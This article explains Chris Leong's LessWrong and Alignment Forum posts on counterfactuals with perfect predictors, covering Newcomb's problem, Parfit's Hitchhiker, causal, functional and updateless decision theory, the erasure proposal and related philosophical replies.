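# Chris Leong on counterfactuals and perfect predictors

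## Why a perfect predictor makes some choices look impossible

In decision theory, a perfect predictor is an agent whose predictions of another agent's choices are never wrong. Writers often call it Omega, though the Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* explains that this name sometimes refers to an almost perfect predictor. Such predictors appear in thought experiments on which theories of rational choice disagree, and they also raise a question about what choosing is.

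On most accounts, choosing means comparing counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes how things would be if something false were true, and here it usually concerns an action the agent does not take. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella compares a dry walk with it to a wet walk without it, and only one of those walks will happen. Ordinarily the other still seems possible. But if a predictor that is never wrong has already foreseen that the person will carry the umbrella, the walk without it starts to look impossible, and it becomes unclear what comparing the two could mean.

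Chris Leong wrote a series of posts about this puzzle between 2018 and 2022. They appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for AI alignment research. Leong gave several answers to the puzzle and later withdrew some of them.

### Newcomb's problem and two relatives

The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

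David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, traced the disagreement to two kinds of "if", in a passage that Fusco (2024) reproduces in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*. One-boxers rely on the indicative conditional that if I take one box, I will be a millionaire, while two-boxers rely on the counterfactual that if I took only one box, I would end up a thousand dollars poorer than I will by taking both.

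The two readings give the acts different expected values. A one-boxer can weight each state of box B by its probability given the act, Pr(state | act). One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A two-boxer weights each state by the probability that it would hold if the agent performed the act. Since neither act affects what is already in the box, that probability is the same for both acts. If p is the probability that box B contains $1,000,000, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

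In Transparent Newcomb's problem, you can see inside the large box. It holds $1 million if and only if the predictor expects that you would take only that box if you saw it full. You see the million and must decide whether to also take the $1,000 in the other box.

Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same structure. Yudkowsky's wiki article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes a traveller stranded in the desert and close to death. A selfish driver who is extremely good at reading faces will take the traveller to town only if the traveller can honestly promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has already been rescued and gains nothing by paying. The sum varies between tellings, and Leong's versions make the driver's prediction perfect.

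Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, even when the box is see-through, because nothing done now can change what the predictor did earlier. Once in town, the same person would refuse to pay, so the driver, who predicts this, leaves the traveller in the desert.

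According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. An FDT agent therefore evaluates one-boxing as if the box were full and two-boxing as if it were empty. It takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and pays the driver.

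Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the mapping from inputs to actions that is best overall, judged without updating on what the agent observes. The best mapping sends "I can see that I am in town" to "pay", and "I can see that the box is full" to "take only that box". A UDT agent follows this mapping even when it can see that it has already been rescued or that the million is in the box.

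FDT in particular depends on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. For example, 6288 + 1048 is 7336, but we could ask what else would be true if it were 7337. Similarly, an FDT agent whose procedure outputs "one-box" has to ask what would follow if the procedure output "two-box" instead. There is no settled account of how to answer such questions. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a *Journal of Philosophy* paper defending FDT, grants that a full specification of the theory will need a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals.

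One obstacle to such a theory is the spurious counterfactual, a false statement about what would happen if an agent did X that can be proved only because the agent does not do X. Suppose an agent may take either $5 or $10, and takes the $5. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so it follows that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing. This is absurd as advice, but an agent that chooses by looking for proofs about its own options might find this proof first and take the $5 because of it, which would make the statement logically true.

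### How the contradiction arises

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (Leong 2018) starts with the hitchhiker problem. LessWrong readers broadly agree that the traveller ought to pay, but the problem is surprisingly hard to state formally when the predictor is perfect. The difficulty appears when we ask whether a traveller who never pays is behaving rationally in town.

1. The driver rescues only those travellers who the driver predicts will pay.
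2. The driver's predictions are never wrong, so every traveller who reaches town pays.
3. This traveller never pays, and so is not in town.
4. The question asks what this traveller does in town, and so supposes that the traveller is there.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a contradiction proves everything, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Let T be "the traveller is in town" and let Q be any sentence. From T it follows that either T or Q is true. But T is false, by step 3, so Q must be true. This proof works equally well whether Q is "the traveller pays" or "the traveller keeps the money". Since every answer can be proved, none of them is informative. In a note at the end of the post, Leong credits the LessWrong user cousin_it with discussing the problem many years before and pointing out that inconsistent situations give rise to spurious counterfactuals.

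Before deciding whether to stop, the driver must predict what each traveller would do on arriving in town. A traveller who would not pay never arrives, so there is no arrival for the prediction to be about. The rule that defines the problem therefore already contains the counterfactual that fails. According to the Alignment Forum page, which Leong created, it is unclear what exactly the predictor is predicting. Travellers who do pay cause no such trouble, since they can be in town without contradiction. Leong calls a situation "conditionally consistent" if some agents could be in it without contradiction and others could not.

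The contradiction depends on the predictor being perfect. Leong imagines a driver who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if the number is 1, and otherwise predicts without error. A traveller who never pays now has a one in ten thousand chance of reaching town. Even if the driver drew 120, we can describe the case in which the number was 1 and say what the traveller does there. Leong nevertheless rejects treating every perfect predictor as one with a tiny error rate to avoid the contradiction, because that changes the problem. An agent may reasonably want to act one way when the predictor is perfect and another way when there is even a small chance of getting to town and keeping the money.

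In Transparent Newcomb's problem, you see the million before you choose. The predictor put it there only because she expected you to take that box alone on seeing it full, and she is never wrong, so taking both boxes would contradict what you know. Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) concludes that it therefore does not strictly make sense to ask what you should do at this point. Leong later called a problem whose description is consistent with only one choice a trivial decision problem.

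Taking one box may be the only choice consistent with seeing a full box, but that doesn't make it the right choice, because asking what someone should do requires more than one option to compare. Followers of CDT say that a person looking at a full box should take both boxes, and their opponents say this is a mistake. To settle who is right, we would want to compare a one-boxer and a two-boxer in front of the same full box, but a perfect predictor guarantees that no two-boxer ever sees one. Everyone who sees the million takes one box because the predictor shows it only to people who will do so, and this gives no reason for taking one box.

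Conditional probabilities do not help either. The one-boxer's calculation above used Pr(state | act), which is the probability of the state and the act together divided by the probability of the act. A person who sees the full box and trusts the predictor completely gives two-boxing a probability of zero, so the calculation for two-boxing would divide by zero. The standard evidential theory ranks acts by these conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares note a similar gap in the opaque version, where the theory recommends one-boxing unless the agent is already certain of two-boxing.

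### Determinism and ordinary choices

A predictor that has a program's source code and knows what input the program will receive can work out what the program will do, barring hardware faults and interference by hackers. Computer programs are therefore a partial exception to the common view, noted on the Alignment Forum page, that perfect predictors cannot exist. Leong's *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism* (2022) gives this as a reason not to dismiss Newcomb-like problems out of hand.

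Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. It extends the puzzle to choices that nobody has predicted. LessWrong's entry on Omega likens the predictor to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that calculates the future from complete knowledge of the present state of the universe. If that state and the laws together entail that you will take one box, then they are inconsistent with your taking two, whether or not anyone has done the calculation. Melissa Fusco uses a related idea in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, where she treats the laws of nature as predictors in reply to a dilemma that the philosopher Adam Elga posed for CDT under determinism.

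The same puzzle can arise without boxes. Leong's *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* describes a student who has a test on Friday and is considering whether to study or go to the beach. Suppose that determinism is true and that the student will study. Then the actual past and the actual laws rule out the world in which the student goes to the beach, just as the driver's perfect prediction rules out someone reaching town and not paying. Leong wrote in 2019 that once "you" and your surroundings are specified down to the atom, there is only one decision you can implement. A much less detailed description can also be enough. If we know that an agent always maximises utility and we know what the options are worth, we know what the agent will do except where options tie.

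By 2022 Leong was describing the conflict as one between three beliefs. People ordinarily assume that their choices are not determined before they make them, and that the past and present are fixed independently of the decision they are about to make. The third belief, which science seems to support, is that each brain state at the moment of decision is compatible with only one choice. These beliefs cannot all be true. If several choices were open, each would need a different brain state, but the second belief implies that the agent's present brain state is the same whichever choice they make. Leong thinks quantum mechanics does not resolve the conflict, because it replaces determined outcomes with determined probabilities, which leave no more room for free will.

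Philosophers outside the LessWrong discussion have met the same obstacle. According to Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals must give up one of two plausible claims about what would have happened had you chosen differently. One is that nothing would have violated those laws, and the other is that the universe would have begun in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who imagines two-boxing keeps the past fixed, so the million stays in the box and the perfect predictor turns out to have been wrong. Someone who insists that the predictor is never wrong has to imagine a different past, in which the box was empty all along. The choice between these two ways of imagining makes no practical difference for the student with a test on Friday, but it is worth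 $999,000 when there is a predictor.

### Leong's posts

Leong builds the AI safety movement in Australia and New Zealand, and has also worked as a web developer and run the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship. The main posts in the series are these, with dates from LessWrong's *Counterfactuals* tag page:

- 6 August 2018: *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*
- 14 August 2018: *Logical Counterfactuals & the Co-operation Game*
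- 30 January 2019: *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*
- 3 September 2019: *Counterfactuals are an Answer, Not a Question*
- 30 November 2019: *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*
- 24 April 2020: *What makes counterfactuals comparable?*
- 5 June 2021: *The Nature of Counterfactuals*
- 20 July 2022: *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*
- 5 August 2022: *Counterfactuals are Confusing because of an Ontological Shift*
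- 21 December 2022: *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism*

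## The first proposal: ask what the agent does with an impossible input

Leong's first answer, posted on 6 August 2018 in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, is to change the question about the hitchhiker. Asking what a traveller who never pays would do in town leads to a contradiction. But a person in town receives certain information, such as the sight of buildings, and we can ask how the traveller would respond to that information. Leong concludes that we can meaningfully ask what an agent would do given an impossible input, but not what it would do in an impossible situation.

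### Two answers that Leong rejects

The easiest way around the contradiction is to let the predictor make occasional mistakes, like the driver who picks up anyone once in 10,000 cases. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, does this by leaving some chance that the predictor will be wrong next time. Without that chance, someone who saw the full box and considered taking both would face a "distracting problem of conditioning on a visible impossibility".

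Leong thinks this changes the problem, since agents may want to treat a perfect predictor differently. One commenter on the post asked how anyone could know that a predictor was perfect, since one that is right 99.31% of the time has an even chance of making 100 correct predictions in a row. Leong agreed that nobody could know this in real life, but defended perfection as a useful abstraction.

The other answer is that the driver predicts whether it is logically coherent for the traveller to be in town. The driver picks up only people who are certain to pay, so the driver can expect payment whenever the situation is coherent. Leong doubts that this describes anything concrete about the traveller. "I commit to not paying in this impossible situation" does not look like a meaningful commitment. "I commit to making this situation impossible" does not either, because anyone in a situation would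 seem entitled to conclude that it is possible. Contradictory situations also can't be told apart, because each one implies every statement.

### Worlds with holes, observations and labels

Leong's formal model separates the world, the agent's evidence and the agent's way of deciding. Let x be the agent whose decisions we want to evaluate, here the hitchhiker.

W is a set of "world models with holes". Each is a collection of facts about the world, including the rules of the problem, but with no facts about how x decides. In the hitchhiker problem, t = 0 is the meeting with the driver and t = 1 is the time after the driver has either taken the hitchhiker to town or driven off. The hitchhiker is in town at t = 1 if the driver predicts "Pay", and in the desert if the driver predicts "Don't Pay". Ending up in the desert costs 1,000,000 units of utility and paying costs 50. This gives three worlds:

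| World | Time and place | Prediction | Act | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | t = 0, desert | varies | not in town | 0 |
| w2 | t = 1, town | Pay | varies | varies |
| w3 | t = 1, desert | Don't Pay | not in town | −1,000,000 |

We can fill in the entries marked "varies" only once we know how x decides.

O is a set of possible sequences of observations, with at least one sequence for each world. Here o1 is the experience of being in the desert at the start, o2 is o1 followed by arriving in town, and o3 is o1 followed by still being in the desert. Unusually, Leong also counts the problem statement itself among the observations, as if an oracle had told the hitchhiker the rules. Each sequence therefore includes the information that the driver is perfect, and an agent can respond differently to this than to the information that the driver errs once in 10,000 cases. The first rejected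 answer gives up this distinction.

The fact-derivation algorithm, f, takes a sequence of observations and returns a label for a world. In this problem, f(o1) = 1, f(o2) = 2 and f(o3) = 3. A second function, m, maps each label to its world, so m(2) = w2.

Finally, D is the set of decision algorithms that x might have. Each takes a label and returns an act. Leong uses labels as inputs because some observations do not lead to a coherent world for some agents. For example, if the agent in w2 is one that never pays, then a perfect predictor was wrong. An algorithm that needed a consistent world as its input would have no input in this case, but any algorithm in D can accept the number 2.

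Leong uses these parts to define the missing counterfactual. Let o be a sequence of observations, d0 a decision algorithm that is consistent with o, and d1 one that is not. Then m(f(o)) is a world that an agent using d0 could be in without contradiction, and Leong defines what d1 would do in that world as d1(f(o)). That is, we find the world that the observations describe for agents who could make them, give that world's label to an agent who could not, and see what that agent does.

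### Always Pay and Never Pay

Suppose one hitchhiker uses the algorithm Always Pay and another uses Never Pay. The driver wants to know what each would do in town. The relevant observations are o2, and f(o2) = 2, so the driver works out what each algorithm returns for the label 2.

- Always Pay returns "Pay". The driver predicts this and takes the hitchhiker to town, where the hitchhiker receives the label 2 and pays. The utility is −50.
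- Never Pay returns "Don't Pay". The driver predicts this and drives off. The hitchhiker ends up in w3 with a utility of −1,000,000.

Never Pay is not in town at any point in this calculation. The driver only has to know how the algorithm responds to a certain input, and an algorithm can respond to an input that describes something impossible. For example, if a programmer enters a reading of −400°C into a thermostat's software, the software will turn on the heating, although nothing can be that cold. Leong adds that if Never Pay did receive the label 2, it would know that its situation was impossible according to its model, but its model might be wrong. A commitment not to pay is a commitment to act in a certain way after a certain sequence of observations, so it has a definite meaning even for someone who will never reach town.

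The driver is perfect because, for every algorithm d, the driver's prediction equals d(2), which is also what any hitchhiker who gets to town does. A hitchhiker could end with a utility of 0 only by riding to town and keeping the money. That would require d(2) to be "Pay" when the driver predicts and "Don't Pay" on arrival, but each algorithm in D gives only one output for input 2.

Leong's worry about small error rates does not apply with these utilities. If the driver picks up everyone once in 10,000 cases, Never Pay has an expected utility of −999,900, still far worse than −50. The worry matters when the utilities are closer together, or when the agent's decision rule refers to the predictor's perfection.

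The definition needs a detailed enough set of worlds. Suppose a hitchhiker would pay after arriving in rain but not after arriving in sunshine. If f gives both arrivals the label 2, no algorithm in D can represent this hitchhiker. Leong proposes including such details in the world models, even when they would not normally matter to the decision problem, because they may affect what the driver should predict.

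The method also covers only conditionally consistent situations. Some d0 must fit the observations, because otherwise m(f(o)) is not a consistent world for anyone. Leong hoped to extend the method to questions such as "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?", where no agent's decision makes the supposition true. Treating the false digit as an observation would avoid the contradiction, but Leong admitted that this gives little guidance on answering such questions in general.

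### What updateless decision theory already contained

After publishing the post, Leong reread a description of updateless decision theory (UDT) and added a note acknowledging that UDT already uses something very similar. A UDT agent's mapping can have an entry for an input that the agent will never receive. Leong now saw the post's main contribution as exploring a part of UDT that people do not usually examine in much detail.

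The remaining difference is in the function each approach uses. UDT's "mathematical intuition function" takes an input and returns a probability distribution over execution histories, which are the possible ways the programs that make up the world could run. Leong's f returns a single world model, and only for consistent situations. It is simpler and has a narrower use, but Leong thinks that separating the steps makes two things clearer. First, a UDT mapping includes entries for observations the agent could not make without contradiction. Second, a predictor in a UDT problem predicts responses to inputs that represent situations, which is a broader task than predicting behaviour in the situations themselves.

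We can use the definition's d1(f(o)) to work out what each hitchhiker would do in town, but not why a hitchhiker who has already arrived should pay. To explain that, we also need UDT's ranking of whole mappings.

Two days later Leong published a follow-up on LessWrong, *A Short Note on UDT*, to draw attention to these ideas. It calls an agent "compatible" with a conditionally consistent situation if the agent could be in it, and "incompatible" otherwise. For compatible agents, asking what they do with the input gives the same answer as asking what they do in the situation. For incompatible agents, the response to the input explains the incompatibility. The driver leaves Never Pay in the desert, for example, because of how Never Pay responds to the input for being in town. Leong notes that UDT is not designed for some problems, such as one where the driver rescues only people who run particular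 source code, whatever they would do in town.

The Alignment Forum page on perfect predictors later gave the same answer in brief and noted that it fits UDT's use of input-output maps.

### Cutting the agent out of the world

The longest discussion under the first post was with a critic, apparently Vladimir Nesov, who had been writing about decision theory on LessWrong since at least 2009. The critic objected to the claim that anyone in a situation can conclude that the situation is possible. Suppose a predictor works out what you would do in an impossible situation. The version of you in that calculation may be unable to tell that the situation is impossible, and it will make mistakes if it always assumes that the situation is possible. These mistakes can matter in the real world because the predictor acts on the result.

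The critic therefore thought "meaningless" was the wrong word for the original question, though the question may have been confused. If an impossible input represents an impossible situation, and we can ask what an agent does with the input, then we have a way to reason about the situation. Leong conceded that the word may have been too strong and explained that the intended distinction was between situations and representations. Logically equivalent situations are the same, and all impossible situations are logically equivalent, so an agent that responded to situations directly could have only one response to all of them, even across different problems. Representations are the same only if they are formulated the same way, so an agent can respond differently to each.

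The critic preferred a method with two phases. In the first, the agent looks for every place in the world where its own decision occurs, including inside the predictor, and removes itself from all of them. This leaves a world with holes, much like Leong's. In the second, the agent fills every hole with the same possible action and works out what follows. If the action is "pay", the driver predicts payment and the traveller reaches town and pays. If it is "refuse", the driver predicts refusal and drives off. Neither description contains the agent's program, so the action can't contradict it. When the agent's action depends on what it observes, the agent fills the holes with a whole strategy instead.

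Perfect predictors are the easy case for this approach, because a perfect predictor is one more place where the agent finds itself. It is harder to handle imperfect predictors, such as those too weak to work out what the agent will do, and to decide where the holes should be. If an agent's answer is in fact "No", it is in one sense equivalent to every other "No" in the world, including one written on paper. An agent that identified itself with all of these would conclude that answering "Yes" would change the writing on the paper. The critic called such links "spurious dependencies" and accepted that the method does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals.

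Leong agreed that substitution gives the right result in the hitchhiker problem, but asked how it applies to a real hitchhiker. If we fill the holes with "refuse" and conclude that the driver will not stop, some property of the hitchhiker must explain this. It cannot be an action in the actual history, because the hitchhiker never gets the chance to refuse. We could alter the world, as CDT does, so that the hitchhiker arrives in town anyway, but that situation is impossible, and nothing guarantees that behaviour in it is connected to behaviour in possible ones. We also cannot appeal to how the hitchhiker reasons about contradictory situations, because not every agent can do so. But every real agent responds somehow to any input, even if only by doing nothing or crashing. Leong therefore thought that inputs could justify the critic's substitution.

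The critic replied that the method never pairs an agent with a decision its program would not produce. When the agent looks for itself in the world, it does not yet know what it will decide, and by the time we try out the different actions, the agent is no longer there. This explains well how an agent can deliberate, but it does not answer Leong's question about what a predictor is predicting when the agent's algorithm is already fixed.

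The two came closer to agreeing under *A Short Note on UDT*. The critic first objected that Leong was reducing observations to an index for looking up actions, discarding useful information about what the observations mean. Leong answered that the index was not arbitrary, because any compatible agent would take the same observations to mean it was in that situation. Leong then explained that we have to define what the driver predicts in Parfit's Hitchhiker before we can say what someone should do. The critic then agreed that something is wrong with the problem as Leong understood it, and that UDT cannot handle it either.

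The critic suspected, though, that most people treat the desert and the town as separate scenes that we can set up independently. Someone could then be in town, remember that the driver expected a refusal and drove off, and still have to decide whether to pay. This situation is impossible, but the critic considered it "real enough" for an agent to face. The critic thought that replacing impossible situations with observations was easier to describe but harder to apply to unexpected examples.

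Leong replied that an agent could work out that this memory is impossible. To keep reasoning, it would need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. There are probably several ways to build one, and Leong expected that any reason for choosing among them would ultimately depend on inputs. Leong also denied that UDT fails here, arguing that it already relies on inputs without explaining why. The discussion ended there, but the critic's example exposes a gap. Under the rules of the problem, nobody can be in town after the driver has driven off, so no compatible agent exists to tell us which world the observations represent.

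### Discovering which world is actual

The LessWrong user shminux argued that the difficulty disappears if we stop thinking of decisions as changing the world. According to *Decisions are not about changing the world*, making a decision is the experience of discovering which possible world is the actual one. We are like passengers in a car who predict the route so well that we believe we are driving. On this view, there is no possible world in which a hitchhiker gets a lift and does not pay. The hitchhiker learns either "I am the sort of person who tries to trick the driver, fails and dies" or "I am the sort of person who commits to paying", so we never have to consider an impossible world.

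Leong was already assuming determinism and did not claim that agents change anything. Leong replied to shminux that we still have to define what the driver predicts about a traveller who always refuses. The driver could ask what this traveller would do if they believed the predictor was imperfect, since the traveller could then believe they had reached town. But the traveller might behave differently towards a predictor they believed to be perfect.

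Leong's reply holds up when we try to state the driver's rule using only possible worlds. We can exclude every world in which someone gets a lift and does not pay, but this still allows a world in which the driver abandons a traveller who would have paid. To exclude that world too, we have to say what that traveller would have done in town.

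## 2019: consistent alternatives made by erasing information

Looking at inputs lets us say what the driver predicts about a traveller who never pays. But someone who already sees a full box still has only one choice consistent with the facts, and so no alternative to compare it with. Leong tried to supply one in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, posted on 30 January 2019. The proposal, which Leong calls erasure, is to forget some of the information in the problem, so that more than one choice is consistent with the rest, and then to compare the worlds consistent with what remains.

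### The Co-operation Game

The proposal builds on a game that Leong had described in August 2018, in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 10, and otherwise each gets 0. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Before choosing, Player 2 hears one of two statements:

- Player 2 will inevitably make the same decision as Player 1.
- Player 1 will definitely choose A.

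A rational Player 2 chooses A after hearing either statement, which makes both statements true. But the alternative that Player 2 rejects depends on the statement. If Player 2 hears that the decisions will match, they compare a world where both players choose A with a world where both choose B. If Player 2 hears that Player 1 will choose A, they compare two worlds where Player 1 chooses A. The two cases are otherwise physically identical, and Player 1 has the same information in both. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals depend more on what an agent knows than on the physical state of the universe.

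FDT links two decisions when they involve the same calculation, a relation its developers call subjunctive dependence. In an example from Leong's 2019 post, the link exists from only one player's side, although subjunctive dependence sounds like a fact about the agents themselves. Leong imagines giving each player a different statement. The player who hears "the other will choose A" treats the other as fixed, while the player who hears "the other will choose the same as you" treats the two decisions as linked. The example doesn't specify how the players' programs are related, which a defender of FDT would ask about first.

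One commenter on the 2018 post objected that guaranteeing matching decisions removes branches from the game tree, and so describes a different game. This is true of the formal game, but it also fits Leong's view that the information determines which tree we should draw. Another commenter complained that Leong was assuming determinism without evidence. A third replied that determinism is irrelevant. In the Game of Life, a deterministic grid world that can support computation, someone could build a computer that holds an exact compressed description of the whole world, including itself. We would still have to work out how that computer should make decisions.

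If Player 2 hears both statements, only A is consistent with them and the problem becomes trivial. Leong was content to leave such cases alone in 2018, but in 2019 began allowing counterfactuals that depend on an imagined state of knowledge, made by removing some of what the agent actually knows.

### Raw and decision counterfactuals

Leong makes a raw counterfactual by altering parts of a causal model of the world to get another model that is consistent throughout, including its past. A decision counterfactual changes only the act and its effects. Leong's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose you actually defect. In the decision counterfactual where you cooperate, you are still the kind of person who defects until the moment of decision, when you "magically cooperate".

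CDT uses decision counterfactuals, and Leong thinks they are usually good enough. Making an act fit its past would mean changing the agent's earlier thoughts, then whatever caused those thoughts, and so on back in time. We don't have the data to do this, and the result would rarely matter. For example, someone who imagines carrying an umbrella could also imagine having seen a gloomier forecast that morning, but they would stay dry either way.

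The shortcut fails in Newcomb's problem because the part of the past we would have to change also affects the payoff. For a person who is going to take one box, the decision counterfactual for two-boxing yields $1,001,000, while the raw counterfactual, in which the predictor foresaw the two-boxing, yields $1,000. Leong recommends going back to raw counterfactuals here and building a new decision theory on them.

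The opaque version of the problem needs no erasure, at least when an outside observer analyses it. Leong separates "external" problems, where an observer asks which decision maximises utility, from "reflective" ones, where an agent that knows its own source code asks the same about itself. An agent that knows it maximises utility can consider only what a utility maximiser would do, which may leave a single option. An outside observer can compare one-boxers with two-boxers, because both can face an opaque box without contradiction, and the one-boxers end up richer.

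### Replacing the function

FDT comes closer to Leong's ideal than CDT. It changes the agent's act together with every other decision that depends on the same computation, so the act and the prediction agree. But Leong objects that an inconsistency remains. If the agent's decision procedure f, given input x, yields f(x) = a, then FDT evaluates the other option by supposing that f(x) = b, which is mathematically false.

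FDT's developers accept this. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs "counterpossibles", counterfactuals about logical impossibilities. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has complained that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under such a supposition.

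Leong sees two ways to make sense of it. One is to keep the false supposition and stop the agent from drawing bad conclusions from it. An agent can do this by "playing chicken with the universe", which means that if it ever proves it will take a certain action, it takes a different one. If its proofs are reliable, it will never find such a proof, so it can't rule out its options in advance.

Leong prefers to replace f with a similar function f′ that does return b for input x, so that we don't have to suppose a function returns something it doesn't. The replacement applies wherever the linked computation occurs. In Newcomb's problem, suppose f returns "one-box" and f′ returns "two-box". We put f′ in both the agent and the predictor's calculation. The predictor then expects two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

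Leong requires f′ to be "similar" to f, but leaves the features they must share "as of yet unstated". This is a problem because many functions return b for input x. Some differ from f only on that input and others differ on many, so which one we use may affect how much the agent earns if it has further choices to make. The repair also assumes that we already know which computations are linked.

### Erasure in Transparent Newcomb's problem

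Once you have seen the million, there is only one raw counterfactual. Leong creates a second one as follows.

1. Erase all information about what the agent will decide.
2. Erase the fact that the box is full, since this reveals the decision.
3. Consider every agent that is consistent with what remains. One-boxers see the million and receive it, while two-boxers see an empty box and receive $1,000.
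4. Endorse one-boxing, because one-boxers do better.

Erasure also changes whose welfare counts, from an agent who sees a million to whoever reaches the end of the problem, whatever they saw. It does not replace Leong's earlier proposal, because the predictor still has to work out how a two-boxer would respond to the input for a full box.

We can also erase too much. Suppose you can choose an extra $1,000 or $2,000 after taking one box, or an extra $0 or $10 million after taking both. If we forget everything about how you decide, some one-boxers finish with $1,001,000 and others with $1,002,000, while two-boxers finish with either $1,000 or $10,001,000, so neither act has a definite value. We could restore definite values by remembering that you maximise utility, since you would then take the larger sum. But a utility maximiser's first choice is also determined, so remembering this brings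 back the original difficulty.

Leong solves this by evaluating policies that cover all three choices: how many boxes to take, what to pick after taking one, and what to pick after taking both. Each choice has two options, so there are eight policies, and each leads to a definite sum. The best ones take both boxes and then the $10 million. Since the policy already determines what happens later, we can safely forget that the agent maximises utility.

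### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own source code may take $5 instead of $10 because it finds a spurious proof that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

Leong removes the problem by making the agent forget that it is a utility maximiser. It remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is then 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p dollars, which is greatest when p = 0, so it should always take the $10. Every value of p describes a possible agent, and the calculation uses no false supposition. The agent also doesn't need epsilon exploration, which means occasionally taking a random action to keep both options possible. Leong regards chicken-playing proof methods as tricks for making the agent act as though it had forgotten.

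A commenter on Leong's post, apparently the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, thought Leong had answered a different question. Leong was judging a finished agent from outside. The commenter saw the task as designing an agent that will pick the $10 even though it can read its own code, and such an agent has to reason about actions it may know it won't take.

The commenter also suggested that the purpose of decisions is to make bad outcomes inconsistent. Leong thought this made sense only as an analogy, because any situation you are in must already be consistent, and preferred to talk about an agent's response to an input. The commenter replied with an example in which a predictor cooks you dinner, choosing only from dishes it predicts you will eat. The commenter argued that you should refuse dishes you dislike, even though you know when you are served one that you will eat it. The commenter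 meant literally that refusing makes the bad outcome impossible. Leong then proposed combining input-output maps with erasure.

They also disagreed about how much erasure explains. Leong argued that a rule for what to forget would give us logical counterfactuals without further work. The commenter answered that forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong admitted exaggerating slightly, but pointed out that deontology and virtue ethics leave a lot open too, and thought it would be easier to explain why we should care about consistent alternatives than about contradictory ones. The commenter had the stronger argument, because in each of Leong's examples we choose what to erase by looking for what will leave a sensible comparison. Leong said at the time that little thought had yet gone into a general method.

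When asked how erasing information differs from an updateless approach, Leong answered that UDT gives a decision once we have a decision tree and know which choices are linked. He intended erasure as a way to find those links.

Leong first guessed that erasure works wherever FDT is meant to be optimal, which is where rewards depend only on an agent's actual or predicted outputs. This excludes a problem that rewards only agents who pick the first option in alphabetical order. But Leong thought some problems outside this class were also fair, such as one where the reward depends on both an agent's output and whether its program runs for a long or a short time. A program that could work out the best combination, and then either stop at once or keep running, could win in every case.

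### A reply on behalf of causal decision theory

A causal theorist need not accept that decision counterfactuals are inconsistent in any damaging way. Suppose determinism is true and someone chose option a. Standard theories of counterfactuals must choose between two claims: if the person had chosen differently, there would have been no "miracle" (a violation of the actual laws), and if the person had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same. Those laws and initial conditions together entail that the person chooses a, so combining the claims implies that if the person had not chosen a, they would have chosen a. Gallow keeps both claims but, unlike standard theories, does not allow them to be combined.

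Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with causal models, which list variables and how they influence each other. To find out what would have happened, we set the choice to a new value, cut it off from its causes, and hold fixed everything it doesn't influence. One correct model contains the choice and whether there is a miracle, and another contains the choice and the initial conditions. The choice influences neither, so each stays the same in its own model. But a correct model can only include variables whose values can occur in every combination. No correct model can contain all three variables, because a different choice can't occur with the same initial conditions and no miracle. The theory therefore leaves open whether the initial conditions and the absence of a miracle would have stayed the same together.

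A pair of bets shows why a causal theorist would want this result. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take a. But suppose that choosing differently would have required a miracle. If you take a, you get $10 but b would have paid $11, and if you take b, you get $1 but a would have paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends b in either case. On Gallow's account, no miracle would have happened whatever you chose, so CDT recommends a.

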